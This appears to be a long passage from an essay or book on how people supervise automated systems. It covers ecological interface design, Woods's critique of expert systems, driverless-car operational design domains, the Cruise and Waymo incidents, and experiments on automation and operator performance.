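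Designers often study how people should perform a task and then build the display around that sequence of steps, which can hinder operators if an event requires a different one. Vicente and Rasmussen left the sequence out of their display, so operators can choose any method the equipment allows.

#### The leaking tank

A funnel display would make the leak in the tank visible long before the level moved. Before the leak, both bars show 10 litres a second and the line is vertical. At minute 10, the top bar shows 11 and the bottom bar 10. The line now leans as if the contents were rising by 60 litres a minute, but the level doesn't change. The alarm mentioned earlier, set at a difference of 1 litre a second, would sound at this point, when 300 litres have escaped and the controller can still compensate for another half hour.

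An alarm that only compared inflow with outflow would also go off when someone refilled the tank on purpose. The designer can prevent this by subtracting the rate at which the contents are increasing from the difference. If 14 litres a second flow in, 10 flow out and the contents increase by 4, nothing is missing. If the contents increase by only 3, the tank is losing 1 litre a second.

The other levels of the hierarchy help to rule out a faulty meter. Suppose the inflow meter reads 11 litres a second when the true flow is still 10. The water would seem not to balance, just as with a leak. But the controller would not have opened the valve further, so the valve would still be in its usual position for a flow of 10, whereas in a real leak it would be open wider. The wet floor would also confirm the leak.

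A designer who had thought of leaks could have added this alarm to an ordinary control room. The advantage of ecological interface design is that the designer reaches the same comparison by asking what must be true of a working tank. The comparison also reveals theft, an overflow or an unrecorded pipe, as long as the water bypasses the outflow meter.

### Woods and the problem of finished answers

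By the 1980s, engineers were also building expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from human specialists to diagnose faults or illnesses. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods examined a hypothetical example. A user starts a session, answers the program's questions and receives a solution. The user may ask for an explanation before accepting or overriding it. Woods observed that the user mainly serves as a link between the machine and the world, collecting data for it and carrying out its decisions.

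The user is still responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to overrule the machine. Woods argued that in practice, people who can only accept or reject an answer tend to always do one or the other. Some find grounds to distrust the machine and reject all its answers. Others stop deciding for themselves, because the consequences of wrongly overruling the computer would be too severe for them. Woods called this a responsibility-authority double bind. It does not arise in the same way when a doctor refers a patient to a specialist, because the specialist generally takes over both the decision and the responsibility for it.

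Even a user with real authority may be poor at picking out wrong answers. Suppose a program is right in 95 cases out of 100, and the user always finds the right answer when he rejects a wrong one but always ends up with a wrong answer when he rejects a right one. If he catches three of the five errors but also rejects five of the 95 right answers, the two together are right in 90 + 3 = 93 cases, two fewer than the program alone. The user improves the result only if he rejects fewer right answers than wrong ones, which is difficult when right answers are so much more common.

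One way to check a machine's answer is to solve the problem independently and compare the results. But people may lose the skill to do this if the machine normally does the work, a worry Bainbridge and others had about automatic control. When the machine fails, they also have to solve the whole problem themselves. Woods quotes an engineer's complaint about programs that lay out the wiring of computer chips. The user takes no part in the work until the program leaves five wires unconnected. He does not know why it placed the others as it did, so he has to rethink the layout from the beginning.

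Woods wanted engineers to judge the person and the machine by what they achieved together. He and Erik Hollnagel called the pair a joint cognitive system. A good adviser in such a system helps people to form and test their own plans. It can answer questions about what a step would do, what side effects it would have and what must be true beforehand. Woods described two ways to build such an adviser. One is a program that criticizes the user's plan, for example by warning that a step requires a pump that is switched off. The other is a graphic display of the problem itself, which is close to what Vicente and Rasmussen later developed. Woods still thought automated decisions were reasonable where the environment is too dangerous for people.

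### Automation that people can follow and redirect

Woods and his colleagues later applied this reasoning to automation that acts as well as advises. They asked for observability and directability. Automation is observable if people can see what it is doing, what it will do next and how close it is to its limits. It is directable if they can change part of its work without switching off the rest.

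Automation can be directable without showing operators what it is doing. The autopilot on China Airlines 006 was partly directable, because the captain could use it to lower the nose while it continued to control roll. But it gave the crew little indication of how much it was correcting to keep the wings nearly level. When the captain disconnected it to lower the nose faster, he also removed that correction. On Air France 447, the pilots could not correct the one false assumption that silenced the stall warning.

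A few extra commands could make the tank's controller directable. An operator who suspected a leak could limit the inflow to 12 litres a second, lower the target level to reduce the pressure on a hole near the top, or tell the controller to ignore a faulty gauge and use another. The designer would not have to know why anyone would do these things. But each new command adds combinations to test, and someone may forget that a limit is still in force. The controller must therefore show which settings people have changed.

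Woods later used the term "graceful extensibility" for the opposite of brittleness: a system's ability to stretch when surprises push it to the edge of what it can handle. He argued that every unit in a system, whether a machine, a person or a team, has a limited capacity to adapt, and that surprises will keep testing that limit. A unit that is running out of capacity needs help from neighbouring units, which have to notice in time and have capacity to spare.

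The tank controller's spare capacity is the amount by which it can still increase the inflow. This is 4 litres a second before the leak, 2 at minute 20 and none at minute 40. A warning when half the reserve is gone would come 28 minutes before the level alarm at minute 48, early enough to connect another supply. It would also work if the cause were rising demand instead of a leak. However, extra capacity costs money and looks wasteful while nothing goes wrong. It is also much harder to specify than a mass balance, because nobody can state exactly how much capacity a surprise will require.

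### Objections and replies

Critics have questioned whether ecological interface design is practical outside the laboratory. Such doubts led Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek to write *Beyond Ecological Interface Design*, a 2015 paper on concerns and misconceptions about the method.

#### The analysis is expensive

Describing DURESS took a five-level hierarchy and a set of equations, even though it has only ten controls. A power station has thousands of components to describe. Vicente and Rasmussen also say that their principles are not a "design cookbook", so each new system needs its own analysis and drawings.

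Designers have already done part of the work, because they need mass and energy balances to build a plant. Rasmussen and Lind propose describing the whole plant by its mass and energy flows, so that the same few symbols for storage, transport and distribution apply at every scale. Collecting the reasons for a design is harder, but it takes less work during the project than after the engineers have left.

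Testing adds to the expense. *Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) explains that Woods considers people, their tools and the demands of their work inseparable. Researchers who share this view need to test qualified operators on realistic problems with representative equipment. A quick trial with students would be cheaper but would teach them less about a control room.

#### The displays are complex

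A screen that shows five levels of a plant is harder to read than a row of dials. Vicente and Rasmussen can reply that, by the law of requisite variety, operators must still keep track in their heads of any complexity the screen leaves out. They also design for trained people who use the same display every day and can look at one level at a time.

This reply is weaker when time is short. Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledge that recognizing a familiar cue is fast, but reasoning about an unfamiliar fault is slow and prone to error. They also concede that making cues easier to recognize might hinder reasoning. In that case they would favour reasoning, because operators need the most help with unfamiliar faults. But in a four-minute emergency, a crew may not have enough time to work out an answer, even with a good display.

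#### Sensors may be missing or inaccurate

The accuracy of a mass balance depends on its meters. If each of the tank's meters can be wrong by 2 per cent, their errors can add up to about 0.4 litres a second, so an alarm set at 1 litre a second will not give false alerts. If each can be wrong by 5 per cent, the combined error can exceed 1 litre a second. Raising the alarm threshold to 2 litres a second would prevent false alerts but delay detection until minute 20. Without an outflow meter, operators could not tell a leak from an increase in demand.

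Vicente and Rasmussen list both problems among the limitations of their method. Where a sensor is missing, engineers can sometimes calculate the quantity from other measurements. But the calculation uses a model of the working plant, so a fault that changes the plant can make the calculated value wrong. A display also needs power, so no arrangement of the control panel at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 would have helped while the panel was dark.

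#### The hierarchy is also a designer's model

Whoever draws the hierarchy decides what belongs in it. Vicente and Rasmussen admit that operators have to trust the designer of such a display. In their shoelace example, nobody had thought to show the tension in the lace, which would help reveal a break. An analyst drawing a hierarchy for the DC-10 that crashed at Sioux City would certainly have linked the engines to propulsion, but might not have listed them as a means of steering.

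An incomplete display may even do harm. Vicente and Rasmussen cite a study of management decisions in which people given an incomplete diagram did worse than people given none, because they ignored whatever the diagram left out. In related research, technical experts made the same kind of mistake as novices.

Vicente and Rasmussen answer that a hierarchy depends on fewer guesses than a list of accidents. Mass and energy are conserved whatever breaks, and the original design limits the equipment available for coping with a fault. The crew at Sioux City could steer with the engines because uneven thrust turns an aircraft even if no one planned to use it that way. The argument is convincing for the upper levels of a process plant's hierarchy, where conservation laws apply. It is less convincing for problems such as how a driverless car should respond to a police officer's hand signals, where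 no such law exists.

Vicente and Rasmussen could cite an overview display for nuclear plants, based on similar ideas, that operators at a working plant had received well. This shows that engineers can build such displays, but experiments are needed to show whether they help with unforeseen faults.

#### Operators make mistakes too

Protection engineers can point out that the crew at Three Mile Island did complete the design on site, but did so badly, by cutting the emergency injection. Advocates of better displays reply, correctly, that the crew lacked the facts they needed. But another crew with all the facts might still misinterpret them under pressure. Vicente and Rasmussen themselves say that operators may overlook or misread information on a screen.

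Rasmussen and Goodstein accept that real systems will have to combine automatic protection, prepared instructions and support for improvising. But the same screen may then contain measured facts, rules of thumb and advice based on what somebody once expected to happen, and operators need to know how far to trust each.

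## The case for operating only within stated conditions

Advocates of automatic protection and of better displays both want to keep a system under control when something unforeseen happens. Companies that build driverless cars have the car stop instead. They state the conditions in which it can drive itself, and program it to detect when those conditions no longer hold and move to a safe state. Nobody then has to improvise a response that the designers didn't provide. This requires a safe state to move to, which an aircraft in flight does not have.

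### Stating the conditions

The standard vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. ISO, the international standards body, publishes an equivalent ISO/SAE text under the same title (2021) and has marked it for revision.

The stated conditions make up the operational design domain, which SAE International says can cover the place, the weather, the time of day and the kind of road or traffic. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle drives only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Manufacturers can follow ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), which gives a common format for stating these conditions.

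A car can check some conditions much more reliably than others:

| Condition | How the car can check | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The street is in the service area | Compare its position with a map | The map is out of date |
| It is daytime | Clock and calendar | Very little |
| There is no heavy rain | Cameras and weather reports | Dirt on a lens looks like rain |
| Lane lines are visible | Cameras | Old lines remain after roadworks |
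| Nobody is under the car | Cameras and impact sensors | The car's own body blocks the view |

Manufacturers routinely list the service area and the weather in a car's operational design domain. They are unlikely to list the absence of a person under the car, although the car can move safely only if nobody is there. The operational design domain is therefore only part of the design envelope. It mostly describes the surroundings, and something the designers never considered can still happen on a permitted street in fine weather.

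### Detecting an exit and stopping

Conditions such as visible lane markings come and go, so designers need a rule for how long the car may keep driving itself when one is not met. SAE International gives the example of a system that requires visible lane lines. If the lines fade briefly, the system steers by its map or the vehicle ahead, but if they stay hidden for longer, it alerts the person in the driver's seat.

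Suppose such a car is travelling at 100 km/h, or about 28 metres a second. If its designers allow three seconds without lane lines before the alert, then ten seconds for the person to take over, the car covers about 360 metres outside its stated conditions. Shortening the delay before the alert would make every worn patch of paint trigger one, while lengthening it would let the car travel further without lines. The car therefore has to be able to drive somewhat beyond the domain its designers declare, much as a wing has to carry more than its expected load.

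What happens when a car leaves its stated conditions depends on its level of automation. At SAE's Level 3, the car relies on a person who need not watch the road but must respond to an alert, the "request to intervene". SAE International compares this with a fire alarm, which people can respond to without having monitored it. At Level 4, the level of today's driverless taxis, the car must be able to reach a safe state by itself. Its designers may prevent a person from taking over if that reduces the risk of a crash.

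The safe state is the minimal risk condition, which SAE International defines as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Depending on what has failed and where the car is, it may stop in its lane, pull off the road or return to its depot. An ISO standard on these manoeuvres (ISO, 2024) sets requirements for two basic types, a stop in the traffic lane and a stop on the shoulder. It does not cover how the car detects that it needs to stop.

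Driverless taxi companies also use remote assistance, in which a person at a distant centre gives a car information or advice when it meets something it cannot handle. In SAE International's example, a car stops for a large object in its lane. An assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car it may drive over it. The software still does all the steering and braking. If the distant person did either, SAE International would call it remote driving. This approach therefore still relies on a person to improvise in some of the cases that the designers left open, but that person sees much less than a driver would and gives the car much less input.

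### The UN rules of June 2026

SAE International's definitions are not binding. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulation adopted two parallel texts, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. Under the first, UN Regulation No. 185, participating countries recognize each other's approvals of vehicle types. The second, a Global Technical Regulation, contains the same technical requirements for countries to write into their own laws, which suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. NHTSA (2026), the American road safety regulator, had asked for public comments on the draft to help form the US government's position.

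*The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, sets out the main requirements. Within its operational design domain, an automated car must be at least as safe as a competent human driver. If it relies on a person to take over, it must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition". This is close to SAE's "minimal risk condition", though "mitigated" implies a smaller reduction in risk than "minimal".

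The rules rely less on tests with fixed pass marks than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a reasoned argument, with evidence, that the vehicle is safe), and monitoring once the vehicles are in use. Japan's representative explained this choice in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), a page from a service that tracks vehicle regulation. This approach makes sense for machines whose failures nobody can list in advance, but a safety case, like the risk analyses that Rasmussen criticized, can cover only the hazards somebody has thought of. Even the definition of a road user is unsettled. In May 2026 experts discussed adding animals to it, and some asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects.

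The rules also specify only when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, not how it should do so or where it should end up, according to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of proposed guidance. The examples in the guidance range from stopping in lane to driving to the nearest parking spot. In an April 2026 paper, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE points out that manufacturers must report a car that fails to reach the condition, but not one that reaches it in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define. The UN working party was still reviewing the guidance in September 2026.

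### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 20 feet while maneuvering to reach its minimal risk condition. She survived with serious injuries. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructed the crash from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Smith (2024) points out that the law firm's clients include Cruise and GM, and Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports show Cruise in the best possible light.

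The taxi was empty, and nobody was supervising it continuously. In the next lane, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who had stopped in the crosswalk, and she ended up in the taxi's path. The times below count from the taxi's first contact with her:

| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −4.8 | The paths that the taxi predicts for the Nissan and the pedestrian could meet, but its software does not consider a collision between them |
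| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −0.78 | She enters the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The taxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a degraded mode, which slows the taxi to a stop |
| 8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

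The software classified the collision as a side impact and determined that the car could clear the lane. It relied on what it had tracked just before the impact, when the car's body hid much of the pedestrian from its laser sensors. Exponent also found that a mapping error contributed to the decision to move. Other evidence pointed to a person under the car. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and a front wheel spun because her body resisted the car's motion. The software treated the spinning as a loss of traction and stopped the car early. The car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

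Cruise's remote staff were contractors in Arizona. Within seconds, they received a three-second video of the collision, and within five seconds they had live pictures and sound. They saw the pedestrian land on the hood and heard the bumps, but the car was already pulling over. It had paused for only a twentieth of a second, so they could not advise it in time. Once it had stopped, they could keep it still, which rescuers asked them to do about eight minutes after the collision. Koopman found no sign that they called the emergency services, but a bystander did. Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco did not get clear information about the dragging until 3:45 the next morning, when it looked at the remote centre's data.

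The taxi stayed within its operational design domain throughout. It was on a street where it was allowed to drive, below the speed limit, and Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Checking the stated conditions would therefore not have kept it from moving. The event was nevertheless outside the design envelope, and the manoeuvre meant to make the car safe relied on the same mistaken picture of the surroundings.

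Cruise and Koopman disagree about how much the designers should have foreseen. Cruise staff called tracking a pedestrian through such an accident an "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that the car did not need to predict the exact accident. It had tracked a pedestrian standing in traffic one lane away, and its camera had captured the Nissan hitting her. Either could have served as a warning. The car could also have avoided hitting her by braking as soon as she entered its lane. On the dragging, Exponent concedes that an attentive human driver would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without investigating.

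California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. One reason the state gave was that Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. In November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. GM stopped funding the taxi service a year later.

Koopman suggests a more general rule that, after a collision, a car should not move until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, and should wait briefly for remote staff. This is safer than relying on a better side-impact detector, because the car can start waiting without first identifying the kind of collision.

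### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, which ran driverless taxis there, gives its account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had anticipated dark signals, and its cars treat them as four-way stops, where each driver halts and then takes a turn. Sometimes, however, a car first sent remote staff a request to confirm its choice.

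The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Some cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed. Mijares Torres (2025), in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage*, describes cars that froze mid-ride and videos of cars stopped in the street with hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five were crowding the intersection outside his apartment.

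Waymo has not published the number of requests or the length of the delays. Its remote staff can see a car's camera images and respond to a request by providing information or suggesting a path, while the software controls the steering and brakes. They can do this well for one car at a time, but they can help only a limited number of cars per minute.

Remote assistants can fall behind when many cars need help at once. A hypothetical company has 600 cars and 20 assistants, who each take half a minute to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On an ordinary day, each car makes one request per hour of driving, or 10 a minute for the whole fleet. In a power cut, each car makes one every six minutes of driving, which would be 100 a minute if all the cars kept moving. But cars have to wait for answers, so the fleet settles at 240 cars moving, which make 40 requests a minute,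 and 360 waiting. Each request then takes about nine minutes (360 ÷ 40). The company would need 50 assistants to keep up with 100 requests a minute, but an ordinary day's requests would occupy only five of them.

Waymo says it introduced the confirmations out of caution early in its deployment, and that they worked in smaller outages. Although each car was prepared for a dark signal, the fleet and its remote staff were not prepared for thousands of them in one day. An operational design domain normally describes the conditions around a single car, so it can miss problems that arise across the fleet. The mistake resembles treating power plant failures as independent when one flood can cause them all.

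Waymo eventually paused the service, told the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It says it did this as officials were urging residents to stay off the streets. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called the company to have the cars removed after hearing that they were obstructing emergency vehicles. In either case, people decided that the whole fleet should stop, and the cars had no rule for recognizing this themselves.

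#### What the update can fix

Afterwards, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and training for police and fire crews.

The company has not explained exactly what the confirmations guarded against, but one plausible danger is mistaking a working signal for a dark one. Suppose the cameras fail to see a lit signal once in 10,000 approaches, and on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 really is dark. A signal that looks dark is then about equally likely to be lit or dark, so it makes sense to ask a person. In a district where nine signals out of ten have lost power, the chance that a dark-looking signal is lit falls to about one in 90,000. Knowing about the power cut makes most of the requests unnecessary, as long as that information stays current as power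 returns.

This prepares the cars for another power cut. It does less for other events, such as an earthquake that makes hundreds of cars request help at once, or a mobile network failure that cuts them off from the remote staff. A more general remedy would be to state conditions for the fleet as well as for each car. The hypothetical company could limit the number of cars on the road to what its assistants can support. Once each car was requesting help every six minutes, the limit would be 240 cars, and the company would start parking the others before they got stuck.

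### When stopping is the hazard

The two events seem to support opposite design choices. After the Cruise collision, the obvious choice seemed to be to make a car wait for a person before moving, but two years later in San Francisco, cars that did this helped block the streets. Koopman thinks earlier criticism of Cruise, whose stranded taxis had held up traffic and emergency crews, may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the lane quickly after a collision.

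One way to reconcile them is to require confirmation only for decisions that are rare and could do irreversible harm. Hundreds of cars seldom collide at the same time, so remote staff could review each collision without a long queue. Dark signals do come in large numbers, and a car that treats one as a four-way stop has already slowed down and can still brake.

SAE's definition of the minimal risk condition gives little help with such choices because it mentions only the risk of a crash. A car that blocks an ambulance may be at little risk of crashing. A car with someone underneath has already crashed, and the main danger is that it will move. Some places, such as a railway crossing, a burning tunnel or the fast lane of a motorway, are not good places to stop at all. Designers therefore have to make the car capable of continuing for a while with damaged equipment or in conditions outside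 its domain. This requires them to anticipate more events, which the approach was supposed to make less necessary.

Koopman argues instead that Cruise removed the human safety drivers from its cars too early. A person in the car could have prevented the dragging, and probably many of the strandings. A driver in each car also doesn't have to work through a queue of requests from other cars. But keeping drivers in the cars gives up the main attraction of Level 4 and depends on them staying alert through long periods when the car drives well.

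### Comparisons with human drivers

Supporters of driverless cars can fairly reply that people also run over pedestrians and block intersections. The Nissan's driver hit the woman first and fled. A company can correct a fault in every car at once, as Cruise and Waymo did, whereas when a person makes a driving mistake, usually only that person learns from it. But until the company makes the correction, every car with the same software can make the same mistake.

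The published crash figures are favourable to Waymo. In a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million driverless miles, Waymo's own researchers reported 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, had earlier found 92 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles. Waymo took part in both studies, so independent replication would be welcome, but the company does not control all the evidence, because it has to report crashes to the federal regulator and other people file the insurance claims.

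These figures are good evidence that a car restricted to suitable streets and conditions can have few crashes. They are much weaker evidence about events outside the design envelope, because nearly all of those miles were ordinary driving. Deaths are also too rare for a firm comparison. In the United States, about 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet with that death rate would have had about a 30 per cent chance of no deaths over the 100 million miles that Waymo cited in December 2025. Neither study measures delays to emergency vehicles, so a fleet could repeatedly block fire engines without raising its crash rate.

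## How people perform when automation meets a situation it was not designed for

Even a driverless taxi service relies on people to handle cases its designers did not plan for. Pilots and reactor crews have to do far more in such cases. They must notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and act, often after hours without having to intervene. Better displays and more flexible automation can help only if operators are able to do this. Researchers have been testing whether they can since the 1970s.

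### Why taking over is hard

Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they cannot think how to automate. These usually include watching the automation and taking over when it fails. She called this ironic because automating the rest of the job makes both tasks harder.

Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Experienced operators move a process smoothly to a new setting with very few adjustments. Inexperienced operators overshoot, correct and overshoot again. Physical skills fade without use, so an operator who once ran the plant by hand may be inexperienced again after years of watching a computer run it. If the process starts to swing after he takes over, he cannot easily tell whether the cause is a fault or his own corrections.

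Knowledge fades in the same way. People easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works mainly by acting on it and seeing the results. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators could not be expected to have.

Even a well-practised operator may lack an up-to-date picture of the process. Someone running a plant by hand remembers the latest readings, what they expect to happen next, and what they plan to do about it. This picture takes time to build, so an operator who has to take over at once must act without much of it.

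Monitoring the automation is no easier. In laboratory studies, even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. An alarm can replace continuous watching, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Having operators write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

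The operator also has no good way to check the computer's decisions, a job Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The computer works faster than he does and considers more variables, so he cannot repeat its reasoning as it goes along. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable. But if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, his judgement is a poor test of it.

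Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is a review and an argument, and the experiments it cites are less one-sided than its conclusions. Ephrath and Young found that people performed better by hand when controlling a single variable, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. In another study by Ephrath, computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their work. Johannsen and Rouse found that pilots using an autopilot planned less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot gave them time to think. Automation can therefore help people deal with a problem, particularly when it handles a task other than the one that has gone wrong.

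### Technicians and an expert system

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The program requested tests and observations, the technicians supplied the results, and the program worked towards a diagnosis. Woods had criticized this arrangement for leaving people responsible for answers they could only accept or reject.

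The work often did not go as the program's designers had expected. Some problems were beyond the program's abilities, some instructions left out details that the technicians had to fill in, and sometimes an earlier mistake had sent the program in the wrong direction. The technicians needed their own knowledge of the equipment to correct the course of the diagnosis, and those who took an active part did better than those who only followed the program's instructions.

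This supports Woods's argument that the person has to do more than collect data. It is weaker evidence about what would have happened with a different program, because testing that requires giving comparable people different tools for the same problem.

### A flight-planning tool that treated forecasts as certain

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, made such a comparison. They recruited 30 airline pilots, who had on average 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience, and asked them to reroute flights around bad weather. Ten pilots used each of three versions of a planning tool:

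- With the sketching version, the pilot drew a route on a map and the computer calculated fuel, arrival time and altitudes.
- With the second version, the pilot could also ask the computer for the shortest route within chosen limits, such as no more than light turbulence.
- The third version added a route that the computer proposed as soon as it detected a problem, without waiting for a request.

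Each pilot trained on one version of the tool and then worked through the same four cases. In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the tool automatically proposed a poor route. It treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe thunderstorms, although summer storms in Texas can grow quickly and close such a gap. A route further west was safer.

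The first and third cases gave these results:

| Number of pilots out of 10 | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: chose the computer's route, or drew the same one | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Case 3: chose the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Case 3: worked out more than one kind of route in detail | 5 | 3 | 9 |

*An empirical evaluation of graphical interfaces to support flight planning*, an account of the same experiment, describes the result for the third case more strikingly, saying that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That was four pilots, compared with one in the sketching group. If the design made no difference, chance would put one or none of those five pilots in the sketching group about 15 per cent of the time.

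Nine of the ten pilots who received an automatic proposal compared it with a different kind of route, so they did not accept it blindly. Several drew the western route, rejected it only because it crossed moderate turbulence towards the end, and fell back on the eastern route the computer had proposed. They did not examine the eastern route as critically.

In the first case, all 30 pilots flew north of a storm, and the computer's route passed fairly close to it. The ten pilots who sketched their own route had to choose it one leg at a time, so they zoomed in on the point where the shorter path turned towards the storm. They began to wonder whether the forecast might be wrong, and six gave the storm more room. Most pilots who received a finished route looked at it on the national map and thought it was fine. Only the sketching tool made pilots look at the part of the map where the uncertainty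 mattered, so Layton and colleagues consider "overreliance" a shallow explanation.

They had not predicted this result. They had expected suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they had overlooked the uncertainty in the first case, so they did not realize the same effect would apply there.

Making people do more of the work also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south of a storm, into headwinds, and used about 3 per cent more fuel than on the northern route. Three sketching pilots had never looked at the winds. In the third case, one sketching pilot took such a wide detour round the weather that he used 24 per cent more fuel than a reasonable western route needed. Another drew the poor eastern route himself, choosing each leg by looking only at the nearest storms, and afterwards said the western route was clearly better.

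Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined these results with those of 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that a suggestion that arrives while people are still evaluating the problem can change how they assess the situation as well as which solution they choose. According to Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, the tool improved performance on average but occasionally harmed some users when it was brittle.

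A designer could delay the computer's suggestion until the person has drawn up a plan, and then use it to critique that plan, as Woods proposed. This would keep the computer's help with winds and fuel while giving the person a reason to look at the weather first. The experiment did not test this design.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Other researchers have varied how much of a task a machine does. They usually divide the task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For the leaking tank, a computer could display the flows, work out that there is a leak, recommend shutting the outlet, or shut it. A system has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or leaves the person less to do within a stage.

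In 2014 Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. They expected more automation to improve performance while everything works, but to make it worse when the automation fails. They called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the example of a computer that helps surgeons navigate during an operation. The more the computer does, the faster and more accurate the surgeons should be while it works, and the more an error or breakdown should harm their performance.

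The experiments used very different tasks and seldom reported the size of their effects, so the meta-analysis converted each result into ranks. Suppose an experiment compares three degrees of automation, and people perform equally well with the lower two and significantly better with the highest. The three conditions form three pairs. In two of them, performance is better with more automation, and the third is a tie. Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1, is then 2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. Averaging the values across experiments gave:

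| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Situation awareness means knowing what state a system is in and what it is likely to do next. Researchers can measure it by stopping a simulation and asking people for current values. The meta-analysis also counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice, as signs of poor awareness.

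In one of the experiments, by Li, Wickens and colleagues, people controlled a simulated robotic arm. With more automation, their routine performance was better and their workload was lower, but their awareness was poorer. Of the 11 experiments that measured awareness, however, four found that the degree of automation had no effect on it, and two found that it improved with more automation.

The averages show how consistently performance rose or fell, but not by how much. A correlation of −0.34 could come from differences of a second or of several minutes. Differences that were not statistically significant counted as ties, so small experiments tended to pull the averages towards zero.

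The meta-analysis also suggests that the risk grows when the machine starts to choose actions instead of only analysing information. In six experiments that crossed this boundary, the degree of automation had an average correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a breakdown. The second average seems to come from only two of the six experiments, with correlations of −0.82 and −1, so the importance of the boundary is still a plausible hypothesis. It would explain the flight-planning results, because pilots who choose a route themselves have to look at the information they would need if the computer were wrong.

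The choice of participants limits how far these results apply. Participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments, military personnel new to the task in one, and experts in the simulated work in only three. The meta-analysis found no sign that expertise changed the pattern, but three experiments are too few to rule out an effect.

### Licensed crews in reactor simulators

Jamieson and Skraaning have questioned whether the lumberjack effect occurs in complex work. Their *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018) re-examined four studies, most of them from the Halden research project in Norway, that used full-scope nuclear power plant simulators, which reproduce a whole plant and its control room.

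In a 2009 study, automation brought a reactor from a cold start to half power by itself. The operators, who were not used to automation that ran the whole plant, had to help when something failed. The researchers searched their measurements, videos, logs and interviews for times when an operator lost track of events. They judged that the operator was in the loop in 127 cases and probably out of it in 17. After plant experts examined those 17 cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

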